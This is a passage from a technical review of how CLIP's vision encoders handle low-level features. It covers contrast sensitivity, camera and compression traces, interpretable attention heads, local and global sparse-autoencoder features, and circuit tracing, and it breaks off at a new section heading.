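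Cai and colleagues point out that their scale of 60 pixels per degree is arbitrary. At 30 pixels per degree, every pattern would count as half as fine, and the model's curve would shift relative to the human one. The tests also measure only each encoder's output, so they show that CLIP responds unevenly to stripes but can't identify the internal detectors responsible. Someone could look for those detectors by showing the same stripes to a CLIP model with a sparse autoencoder and recording the tuning curves of its early features.

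### Asking CLIP whether it contains a pattern

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) objected that the angle between vectors may be an unnatural measure to impose on the model, and used text instead. They compared CLIP's vector for a noise pattern with its vectors for two captions, such as "an image with a pattern" and "a flat image", and counted the closer caption as the answer. The threshold was the contrast at which half of the answers were "pattern". They averaged the results over 20 pairs of captions.

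CLIP's sensitivity curve was higher and much flatter than those of the chat models in the study. The flatness fits Cai and colleagues' finding that CLIP lacks the human peak, although the curve lacks the irregularity they found. The height is harder to interpret, because CLIP may seem sensitive only because of the captions. If its vector for plain grey is almost as close to the "pattern" caption as to the "flat" one, a very faint pattern will be enough to change its answer.

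### Blurring makes CLIP's errors more human

If CLIP uses fine detail that people miss, removing that detail should make its mistakes more like theirs. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested this on ViT-H-14, a large OpenCLIP model. They used distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes that people had classified after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Error consistency is 0 if two observers fail on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always do:

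| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

The blur was slight, 2.5 pixels wide, and involved no retraining. Part of the gain may come from the lower accuracy, since Wolff and colleagues show that two observers can reach the highest error consistency only if they are about equally accurate. They also chose the width that worked best on these same images. But when they replaced the blur with a filter based on separate measurements of human contrast sensitivity, error consistency was 0.365, almost as high. This makes it much more likely that the blur works by removing what people don't see at a glance.

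The effect was stronger in OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel patches than in those with 32-pixel patches, which fits the earlier evidence that processing images in finer detail tends to make models rely more on texture.

Other networks also respond to a wider range of detail than people do. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to lower accuracy to 50%. People depended on a band one octave wide, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. The 76 networks, whose listed types don't include CLIP, depended on bands two to four times as wide. Noise outside the human band therefore lowered the networks' accuracy but barely affected people's.

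### What CLIP's output reveals about the camera

A photograph carries traces of how it was taken and processed. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, sharpening exaggerates edges, and lenses and sensors differ in blur and noise. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 47 encoders preserve these traces. Of the encoders, 24 were trained on images with captions (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and the similar SigLIP), 11 on images with class labels, and 12 on images alone (self-supervised).

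The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to read a label from its output:

| Label | Options | Chance | Encoders trained on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 6 | 16.7% | Over 80% for the best |
| Amount of sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the best |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | Over 80% for the best |
| Resizing method | 4 | 25% | Well above chance for the best |
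| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | Over 20% for all, over 30% for some |

The six JPEG settings are all in everyday use, and few people could tell them apart by eye. The classifiers also predicted the camera model, out of 88, and settings such as exposure and aperture better than chance.

A classifier might guess the camera from the subject of the photo, so Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that leaves a border about 3 pixels wide, from which the encoders could no longer recognise objects. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. At least one encoder still reached 30% accuracy in identifying the manufacturer, which is remarkable for such a narrow border.

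Self-supervised encoders generally did worst at predicting processing labels, and none reached 30% for the manufacturer. The encoders also differed on whole photographs. For CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. Subject matter may contribute to both figures, since people photograph different things with their phones, but both encoders received the same pictures.

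### When the trace outweighs the content

These results are compatible with CLIP's uneven response to faint patterns, because Cai and colleagues measured how far a pattern moves the whole output, while a linear classifier can search for one direction in which a trace always moves it. Suppose a JPEG setting shifts CLIP's vector, which has length 1, by 0.02 in the same direction for every image, turning it by only about 1 degree. If other differences between images cause variations of only 0.005 in that direction, a classifier can still read the setting almost perfectly.

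Such a small shift can decide which of two images is nearer to a third when both are otherwise about equally similar to it. To measure the effect, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to find the other photo of the same subject among photos of different subjects. Some encoders were almost always right when the wrong options came from the other type of camera, but accuracy could drop below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photo. Encoders trained on captions were affected most.

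In a second experiment, the researchers classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy changed considerably when the pictures of the correct class had one JPEG setting and all the others had another, again especially in encoders trained on captions. This arrangement is artificial, though, and when the settings were assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with a single setting for all images. The traces therefore probably cause few errors in ordinary use unless they happen to correlate with the content.

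### Why training on captions preserves the traces

Camera settings and caption content are correlated to some extent in the kind of data CLIP is trained on. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images with camera data. Pictures with captions about football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The optical traces of a long lens are therefore weak evidence for a caption about football, and because CLIP's loss rewards picking the right caption out of thousands, it will reward the encoder for using them.

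To test this explanation, the researchers trained small models with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million images. The link between camera settings and caption topics was weaker than normal in one set, normal in another and stronger in the third. The stronger the link, the more the type of camera tended to interfere with retrieval. This held for three architectures, but a classifier's accuracy at reading the camera settings followed no clear pattern.

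The other likely cause is that Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by random cropping. Self-supervised methods such as DINOv2 randomly blur training images, change their colours or turn them grey, and teach the encoder to give the altered versions similar outputs. When Ramos and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on captions with DINOv2's colour changes and blurring, processing labels became much harder to predict from its output, and camera labels somewhat harder. This can't be the full explanation, because some SigLIP models preserve less information about JPEG settings despite being trained without such alterations.

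The traces don't seem essential to recognising objects. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to pretrained encoders, including CLIP, and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. The layer also made resizing and camera labels harder to recover, which suggests that CLIP's output represents these traces in overlapping directions. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same or rose slightly, and it often improved on distorted photographs and sketches.

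### Telling generated images from real ones

Sensitivity to such traces can help detect AI-generated images. CLIP's output distinguishes these images well from photographs, and *Invisible Shortcuts* offers a partial explanation. It reports that ResNet-50 classifiers became better at detecting generated images when they were trained on images whose JPEG settings predicted their class. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 do substantially worse than CLIP at this task, and suggests that their training suppresses sensitivity to fine patterns.

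Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found that CLIP's vectors for paintings by people and by AI form largely separate groups along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. He then altered generated paintings to move their vectors along the first direction. One vector moved by 0.40, a large shift for vectors of length 1, although no pixel value changed by more than 4.4% of the full range and the picture looked almost the same. Details that people barely notice can therefore strongly affect CLIP's output, at least when they are designed to do so.

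Fine detail can't be the only thing that separates the two groups. They remained largely distinct after Asperti shrank the paintings to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, and became thoroughly mixed only at 24 by 24. He also argues that compression plays no part, because resaving the images as PNG files left CLIP's vectors unchanged. But PNG preserves every pixel, including any traces of earlier JPEG compression, so the vectors were bound to stay the same. Recompressing all the paintings with one strong JPEG setting would be a better test.

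## What becomes of low-level features in CLIP's last layers?

CLIP's output retains traces of the camera and of JPEG compression, so some fine detail reaches the end of the network. This doesn't show whether colour, texture and shape survive only as traces that a trained classifier can find, or whether CLIP converts them into something it can compare with words such as "red" or "striped". A transformer's output is a sum, so researchers can work out what each part of the network adds to it.

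### The output as a sum

Every layer adds its result to the class token. Before the final rescaling to length 1, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore write the image's vector as

$$v=Pz_0+\sum_l P\,m_l+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{l,h,i},\qquad c_{l,h,i}=P\,A_{l,h,i}\,W_{l,h}\,z_{l-1,i}$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to it, and $P$ is the projection into the space that images share with text. The last sum runs over layers, heads and tokens. In each term, head $h$ of layer $l$ takes token $i$ from the previous layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_{l,h}$, and weights the result by the attention $A_{l,h,i}$ that the class token gives to that token. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, which the researchers do take into account.)

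Each term lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so its dot product with a caption's vector is its contribution to the match between image and caption. Adding up one head's terms over all tokens gives that head's contribution, and adding up one patch's terms over all heads and layers gives the patch's.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet and measured how well the model still classified images. Replacing the terms of all the MLPs at once lowered the accuracy of three OpenCLIP models by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing the terms of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. So nearly everything that distinguishes one image's vector from another's comes directly from the last four attention layers.

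This test measures only direct effects. When the researchers replaced an early layer's term in the sum, the later layers still received that layer's real output. So an edge detector in layer 3 may be essential to later layers, even if layer 3 directly adds almost nothing useful to the final vector.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) worked backward from the last layer, replacing the contributions of one layer, then two, and so on. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero after a few layers were replaced. In models trained on ImageNet, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so captions can't be the reason that CLIP's output forms so late.

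### Labelling a head with sentences

ViT-L/14 has 16 heads in each layer, so 64 heads produce most of its output. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled these heads with an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Take the dot product of every contribution with every sentence in a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
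3. Remove that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, then return to step 2.

The algorithm looks for variation because a head that added the same vector to every image would reveal nothing about any of them. If a head's output matches "Image with a red color" strongly for some pictures and weakly for others, it carries information about redness. Write $c_k$ for the head's contribution to image $k$ and $\bar c$ for its average over $K$ images. The algorithm tries to find the set of sentences $T$ that maximises

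$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert \text{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $\text{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that the sentences in $T$ can express.

As a check, the researchers reduced each head's output to the part that 60 sentences could express and replaced every other term in the sum with its average. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the unaltered model. This is limited evidence that the sentences describe the heads well, because each head in this model outputs only 64 numbers per token, and almost any 60 different directions would cover most of those 64 dimensions. Better evidence is that random directions gave lower accuracy than the sentences at every set size, including sets of only 10.

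The labels also depend on the pool of sentences, which ChatGPT wrote. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked it for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This made it easier for a colour head to get a clear label than for a head that represents something the pool hardly mentions.

### Heads for colour, texture and shape

| Layer and head | Property | Some of the top descriptions |
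|---|---|---|
| 22, head 11 | Colour | Charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop, red |
| 22, head 10 | Colour | Yellow, orange, cold green tones, pink |
| 21, head 9 | Colour | A blue palette, purple, pink, orange |
| 22, head 0 | Texture | Pointillism, woven baskets, houndstooth, quilting |
| 22, head 1 | Shape | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, sphere |
| 22, head 2 | Location | Urban park, home interior, subway station |
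| 21, head 11 | Location | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last. "Location" means the kind of place in the picture, or where in the world it was taken, and is not related to the position detectors of the early layers. The paper's main text puts the texture head in layer 23, but its appendix lists the same descriptions under layer 22, head 0. Other heads respond to the number of objects or to printed letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* notes that Basile and colleagues (2025) also report letter-reading heads in late layers.

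The patch tokens must still hold information about colour, texture and shape in layer 20 or later, because these heads get it from them. The heads turn this information into directions that match words, which is consistent with the late neurons and features that respond both to a colour and to its printed name. Black, white, grey and sepia are also among the top descriptions of two colour heads, which is further evidence that CLIP treats them as colours.

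The simple properties that reappear in this way are ones people mention in captions. None of the roles Gandelsman and colleagues highlight concerns edges or line angles.

Two further results support the labels. When the researchers searched for similar images using only one head's contributions, a colour head returned images with similar colours and a counting head returned images with the same number of objects. They also split the heads' contributions by patch and found that, for the direction labelled "isosceles triangle", the largest came from patches that showed triangles, although TextSpan had used no spatial information.

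### How many heads have a clear role?

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no single role. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) counted the heads that do have one in six CLIP models. ChatGPT labeled each head in the last four layers based on the head's top five descriptions. Three language models then judged whether each description fitted the label, and a description counted only if all three agreed that it did. The share of heads with five fitting descriptions ranged from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

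These shares are probably too high, because some labels are too general. Of the eight heads that passed in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, one is labelled "Descriptive" and another "Descriptions", which would fit almost any sentence. The test can also be too strict. Head 11 of layer 22, which Gandelsman and colleagues use as their example of a colour head, didn't pass.

All six models have at least one fully consistent colour head, nearly always in the last two layers. Only the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B has such heads for patterns and shapes. Training on captions therefore seems to regularly produce a late colour head, while CLIP models may spread texture and shape over several heads.

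Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that such spreading is common. They extended the decomposition to transformers without a text encoder by learning a linear map from each component's output to CLIP's space. They found no simple one-to-one match between components and properties such as colour or texture, so they scored every component on every property. A component's score for "pattern" measures how closely its output follows the model's whole output along the text vectors of phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern". With a leopard-print handbag as the query, the components that scored highest for pattern retrieved leopards, and those that scored highest for fabric retrieved other glossy bags. These examples come from models other than CLIP.

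### What happens when researchers remove heads

If a head is labelled correctly, removing it should affect tasks that depend on the labelled property. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the location heads of a ViT-B/16 model, its accuracy at naming the country in a photograph fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

Removing the colour heads from a ViT-B/32 model reduced its accuracy at recognising objects only slightly, from 87.6% to 87.2%, while removing the object heads reduced it to 86.0%. Such small changes are hard to interpret, because removing a head can also improve performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a ViT-B model one at a time and found that average recall in an image-and-text search rose by up to 1.2% without one of them. Testing how well CLIP names colours without its colour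 heads would be more informative, but Madasu and colleagues did not include such a task.

The best-known removal experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often relies on the background, so it does worst on birds whose background doesn't match their type. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of the location heads in ViT-L/14 with their averages, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their scores to pick ten components of a CLIP ViT-B/16 and got a similar improvement, from 50.7% to 74.4%. These results support the location labels, but they don't test whether the colour and texture labels are equally accurate.

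### The ResNet encoders

The output of CLIP's ResNet encoders can't be written as a sum of the layers' contributions, because a ReLU follows every addition. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore splits only the final step, in which attention pooling combines the neurons of the last convolutional layer. It divides the result of this step into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one pooling head.

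A neuron-head pair is simpler than a whole neuron. When the researchers replaced each pair's contribution with its main direction, scaled by a number for each image, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same with whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. Some pairs also have a narrower meaning than their neuron. For instance, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, while its pair with head 21 responds mainly to butterflies on clothing. Many pairs are still polysemantic. The method might show whether the neuron that responds to both yellow things and the word "yellow" passes on the colour and the word through different heads, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

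### Reading concepts from the weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images that researchers feed into the model. If few of them were purple, a head for purple would show little variation. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing the matrix $W$ of each head directly. They split it into components, much as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did with the patch filters, using the singular value decomposition:

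$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,v_k u_k^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Wz=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot z)\,v_k$$

The head measures how much of the direction $u_k$ a token contains, multiplies the result by $\sigma_k$, and adds that amount of the direction $v_k$ to the class token. With one pair of directions, the head might measure redness in a patch and add a direction that matches the word "red".

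To describe a direction $v_k$, Gentile and colleagues project it into CLIP's shared space and approximate it as a sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million concepts. They first choose the phrase most similar to the direction. If $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far and $r$ is the part of the direction that they don't yet explain, the next phrase $t$ is the one with the highest

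$$\text{score}(t)=r\cdot t+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}t\cdot s$$

where each phrase stands for its text vector. The left-hand term rewards a phrase for explaining what is left, and the right-hand term for resembling the phrases already chosen. This makes the lists easier to read, but it also builds in some of their coherence. A direction that represented both red things and telephones could end up with a list that is only about red.

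They applied the method to the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which have 4,096 such directions. The strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23 got "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Several other results agree with TextSpan's. Head 4 of layer 20 has descriptions such as "Image with a pair of subjects", and its main direction got phrases about pairs of people and things. Head 7 of layer 22 has descriptions of all four seasons, and its main direction is about winter. One method uses the head's activity on images and the other its weights, so this agreement is good evidence that the labels reflect the model and not just the choice of pictures. (The weight method isn't entirely free of image data, as its authors describe it, because it subtracts the average vector of a large image collection before matching directions with phrases.)

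The finer units also allow more precise edits than whole heads do. On Waterbirds, setting $\sigma_k$ to 0 for the directions related to backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for removing whole heads in the same way.

Descriptions were less accurate and less coherent for layers further from the output. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this may be because earlier layers represent simpler features, while ConceptNet consists mainly of higher-level concepts. They also suggest that the projection $P$ may fit these layers less well, because it was trained on the residual stream after the last layer and the meaning of a direction can change between layers.

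Researchers could test the first explanation by adding thousands of phrases about lines, gradients and textures to the pool. If it is right, descriptions of the earlier layers should improve most. Learning a separate projection for each layer would test the second explanation. The "earlier" layers here are layers 20 to 22 of 24, where we know of heads for colour, texture and shape. The trend suggests that words would describe layers 2 or 3 poorly, but the experiment didn't include those layers.

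### Local and global features

All these methods examine what reaches the class token. CLIP's output does not use the last layer's patch tokens, but other systems can, and these tokens show how much detail about each part of the image remains. Ro and colleagues analysed them with sparse autoencoders.

A small number of CLIP's patch tokens, called outlier tokens, have unusually long vectors. Previous research has found that they tend to appear in patches with little content, such as plain background. CLIP overwrites the simple local features in these tokens, so they lose information about their own patch, including its position and pixels, and carry information about the whole image instead.

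Ro and colleagues found that outlier tokens are also unstable. When they moved the crop by a single patch, the class token's attention to outlier tokens in ViT-B/16 shifted by an average of 5.4 patches, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other tokens. This gave them the idea for their test of whether a feature is local or global, which compares two crops of each of the feature's five top images. The result is the Contextual Dependency Score:

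1. Enlarge each image so that it is one patch wider and taller than the model's input. Cut out two crops, the second one patch further to the right and one patch lower. For ViT-B/16, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels.
2. Run both crops through CLIP and the autoencoder, record the feature's activation in each shared patch, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1.
3. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the smallest average distance, in patches, that the activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. Divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images.

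With $p$ patches along each side of the input and $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the two maps, the score is

$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\bigl(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\bigr)$$

If a feature's activity in ViT-B/16 always jumps three patches across and four down, it travels 5 patches. The diagonal is 18.4 patches, so the score is 0.27. Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values, and Ro and colleagues drew the line between the two groups by eye:

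| Model | Threshold | Same distance in patches | Local features | Global features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 17,329 (71%) | 7,247 (29%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 27,887 (85%) | 4,881 (15%) |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 | 22,323 (68%) | 10,445 (32%) |

Global features were active mainly in outlier tokens, and local features mainly in other tokens. However, the 336-pixel model also had strong local features in its outlier tokens.

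### Removing each group

To see what the groups are good for, Ro and colleagues subtracted one of them from the patch tokens and trained simple linear models on the rest. The tasks were to classify ImageNet pictures, to label every part of a scene (segmentation), and to estimate how far away each point is (depth). Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and lower depth errors are better:

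| Model | Features removed | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | Global | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | Local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | Global | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | Local | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | None | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| | Global | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
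| | Local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Without local features, segmentation scores fell by 38% to 55%, and depth estimates became worse in every model. CLIP's last layer therefore still holds detailed information about what is where, even though the training task doesn't require it. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and a supervised classifier, so it doesn't depend on captions.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because there are two to six times as many local features as global ones, and the local features account for nearly all the activity in ordinary tokens. Removing them therefore removes most of what the autoencoder found in those tokens. Removing an equally active random set of features would be a useful control. For depth, the researchers also attached the unaltered class token to every patch, which may be why removing the global features did no harm.

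The exception is classification in the 336-pixel model, which improved when either group was removed. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. The gain from removing global features may only mean that a linear classifier can use the remaining information more easily.

### Local features need not be simple

Local features are not necessarily low-level, because the score doesn't measure what a feature represents. A "dog" feature that responds to fur is something like a texture detector, and one that responds to the whole animal is not, but both can count as local because their activity can stay on the dog when the crop moves.

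A local feature can also cover a large area. If a feature for sepia tones is equally active in every patch of an old photograph, its two maps are identical, so it scores 0 and counts as local. A detector for a fixed row of patches would also count as local in ViT-B/16, even though its activity does not depend on the content. The activity moves by only one patch relative to the content, which gives a score of about 0.05.

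An experimenter could test what a "dog" feature responds to by showing CLIP a square of fur without a dog, and then a dog whose fur has the texture of something else. Ro and colleagues didn't sort their features into simple and complex ones, so we don't know how many of the 17,329 local features in ViT-B/16 represent colours, textures or lines.

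## How do low-level features combine into concepts?

CLIP has features for colours, lines and curves in its early layers and features for objects in its later ones. This order is consistent with CLIP building the later features from the earlier ones, but doesn't prove it. A tennis ball feature in layer 9 could depend on the curve features in layer 3, or on other information in the same tokens that nobody has named. To find out, researchers have to trace how one feature affects another, then check by changing the features.

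### A simplified copy of the network

Attention makes it hard to read a transformer's circuits from its weights. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore leaves the inside of each layer unexplained and follows only the residual stream, replacing it at each layer with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This produces a graph called the residual replacement model. Each node is a feature at one layer, and each edge links two features in neighbouring layers. Additional error nodes represent whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

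The researchers average each feature's activation over all tokens, so a curve feature is one node whether it is active in one patch or fifty. Because they need only these averages, they can calculate the edges about 200 times faster, in a few seconds per image.

The importance of the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

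Here $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset, and $m$ is the quantity to explain, usually the model's score for a class minus its average score for all classes. Suppose $u$ is a "green" feature with an activation of 5 and a median of 0, and $d$ is an "apple" feature. Each extra unit of green raises apple by 0.4, and each extra unit of apple raises $m$ by 2, so the edge's importance is 2 × 0.4 × (5 − 0) = 4. This technique, attribution patching, estimates how far $m$ would fall if $u$ were reset to its median and the change could reach the output only through $d$.

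The researchers then select a circuit by working backwards:

1. In the last layer, pick the $k$ features that matter most for $m$.
2. In the layer before, add up the importance of each feature's edges to the features already picked, and pick the $k$ features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods ranked features by their total effect on everything downstream, while this method counts only the effect that passes through the features already picked. If a "grass" feature contributes 10 in total but only 1 through those features, and a "green" feature contributes 3, all of it through them, the earlier methods would pick grass and this one would pick green.

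### Two circuits from an image classifier

The paper's two main examples come from a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, not from CLIP. One circuit, with three features per layer, shows how the classifier recognises a picture of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the important features respond mainly to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. Layer 9 has a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths. It stays active until the final layer, where it contributes heavily to the answer.

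Many features joined by important edges also point in similar directions in the residual stream, as expected if the stream just carries a feature forward. A chain of features for green over six layers may therefore involve little new computation. The interesting steps are those where the meaning changes, such as from round shape to round fruit.

To study a feature instead of a class, the researchers set $m$ to the activation of a layer 3 feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 contribute to a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors contribute to a curve detector in layer 2, and lines and curves together activate the layer 3 feature. The paper calls this circuit mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1. The sequence of detectors is the same, but the Circuits team also showed where each line had to lie along the curve, which a graph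 averaged over tokens can't show.

In a third circuit, for a feature that responds to the left side of an object, detectors for narrow regions of the image combine into a detector for a broader region. One of the important nodes in layer 2 is an error node, so the circuit depends partly on something the SAE didn't capture.

The researchers also used circuits to correct mistakes. The classifier's "freight car" feature depends on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. For seven classes with a misleading cue like this, the researchers used a single image to find the responsible feature and switched it off. Pictures of the real object then scored higher than pictures with only the misleading cue 90.4% of the time, up from 85.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This is better evidence than the circuit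 diagrams, because a feature chosen from one picture affected other pictures as expected from the circuit. But graffiti is hardly a low-level feature, and the experiment again used the classifier rather than CLIP.

### How CLIP's circuits score

The paper includes CLIP in its numerical tests, which use 1,500 random ImageNet pictures and three measures. Faithfulness is the share of the evidence for a class that survives when only the circuit $C$ is left:

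$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

$G$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every feature set to its median. If the class score is 12 for $G$, 2 for $\emptyset$ and 10 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (10 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 80%.

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else kept. A low value means the model depends on the circuit, so the paper reports 1 minus completeness. Causality concerns the connections inside the circuit. The researchers remove the circuit's features in one layer and measure the average percentage drop in the activations of its features in later layers.

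| Units kept in CLIP | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, selected | 82.3% | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| SAE features, random | 27.0% | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| Neurons, selected | 32.4% | 95.4% | – |
| Neurons, random | 25.0% | 87.7% | – |

The largest circuits in these averages include much of the network, which helps explain why even random features preserve 27% of the evidence. The completeness scores say little, because removing random features already destroys 84.4% of it. (The paper gives no causality scores for neurons, whose activations can be negative.)

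The causality score is the most relevant measure of whether later features are built from earlier ones. Removing a layer's selected features cuts the activity of the circuit's later features by a little over half, compared with a little under a third for random circuits. So the selected features help activate the later ones, but nearly half of the later activity remains and must come from other sources.

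The supervised classifier scores 94.1% on faithfulness, much higher than CLIP, but its causality score of 54.5% is about the same as CLIP's. Gradients are noisy in vision transformers, and CLIP's faithfulness score depends heavily on a correction that removes or rescales some of the paths along which they flow backwards. The new way of ranking features raised the score only from 50.7% to 52.2%, while the correction raised it to 82.3%.

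### What the circuits leave out

Each circuit describes one image. When the researchers compared circuits for pairs of images from the same class, the selected features overlapped more in the later layers, in both CLIP and the other models. Circuits for two pictures of the same thing can therefore start from rather different simple features. A circuit that begins with "green" explains how the model recognised one apple, but a sliced apple or one in shadow may need another explanation.

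Averaging over tokens causes a different problem. Take one picture with a red square and a green circle, and another with a green square and a red circle, and suppose each object fills one token:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Left token | red, square | green, square |
| Right token | green, circle | red, circle |
| Average of each feature | 0.5 for all four | 0.5 for all four |

The tokens differ but the averages are identical. If CLIP can tell these pictures apart, a circuit made of averages can't explain how.

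The method also doesn't show how one feature affects another. A line feature may activate a curve feature within a single patch through the MLP, or through attention, which brings in a line from a neighbouring patch. The graph contains the same edge in both cases. The paper acknowledges that it captures the roles of attention and the MLPs only indirectly.

Finally, the importance of an edge is an estimate from a slope, so it can be wrong. Suppose the apple feature from the earlier example is $d=\max(0,\,0.4u-1)$. With green at 5, $d$ is 1 and contributes 2 to the class score. The formula gives the edge an importance of 4, but removing green would lower the score by only 2, because $d$ can't fall below 0. The estimate can also be too low. If either green or round alone is enough to activate a feature fully and both are present, a small change in one of them has no effect, so both edges get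 an importance of 0.

### What would count as building a concept?

"Green and round make an apple" could mean two things. The apple feature might add up separate pieces of evidence, or it might require both properties at once. An experimenter could find out by showing CLIP drawings with every combination of the two. With invented activations, the results might look like this:

| Drawing | Adds evidence | Requires both |
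|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 10 | 10 |
| Green cube | 5 | 1 |
| Red ball | 5 | 1 |
| Red cube | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the outer rows minus the sum of the two middle rows is 0 if the feature adds up evidence from its inputs, and 8 if it requires both inputs. Tracing a circuit on a single image of a green apple doesn't show which is the case.

The experimenter would then have to act on the simple features directly. Removing the green feature from the residual stream while CLIP processes the picture of the apple should weaken the apple feature more than removing an equally active but irrelevant feature does. Adding the green feature while CLIP processes a picture of a red ball should strengthen the apple feature. The effects should hold for new pictures, and the experimenter should be able to identify the layer and attention heads that combine the properties. The Circuits team went further with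 InceptionV1 and built working copies of its curve detectors by hand. CLIP's causality score is a start, but it averages over groups of features and doesn't test any particular combination.

### Turning features up

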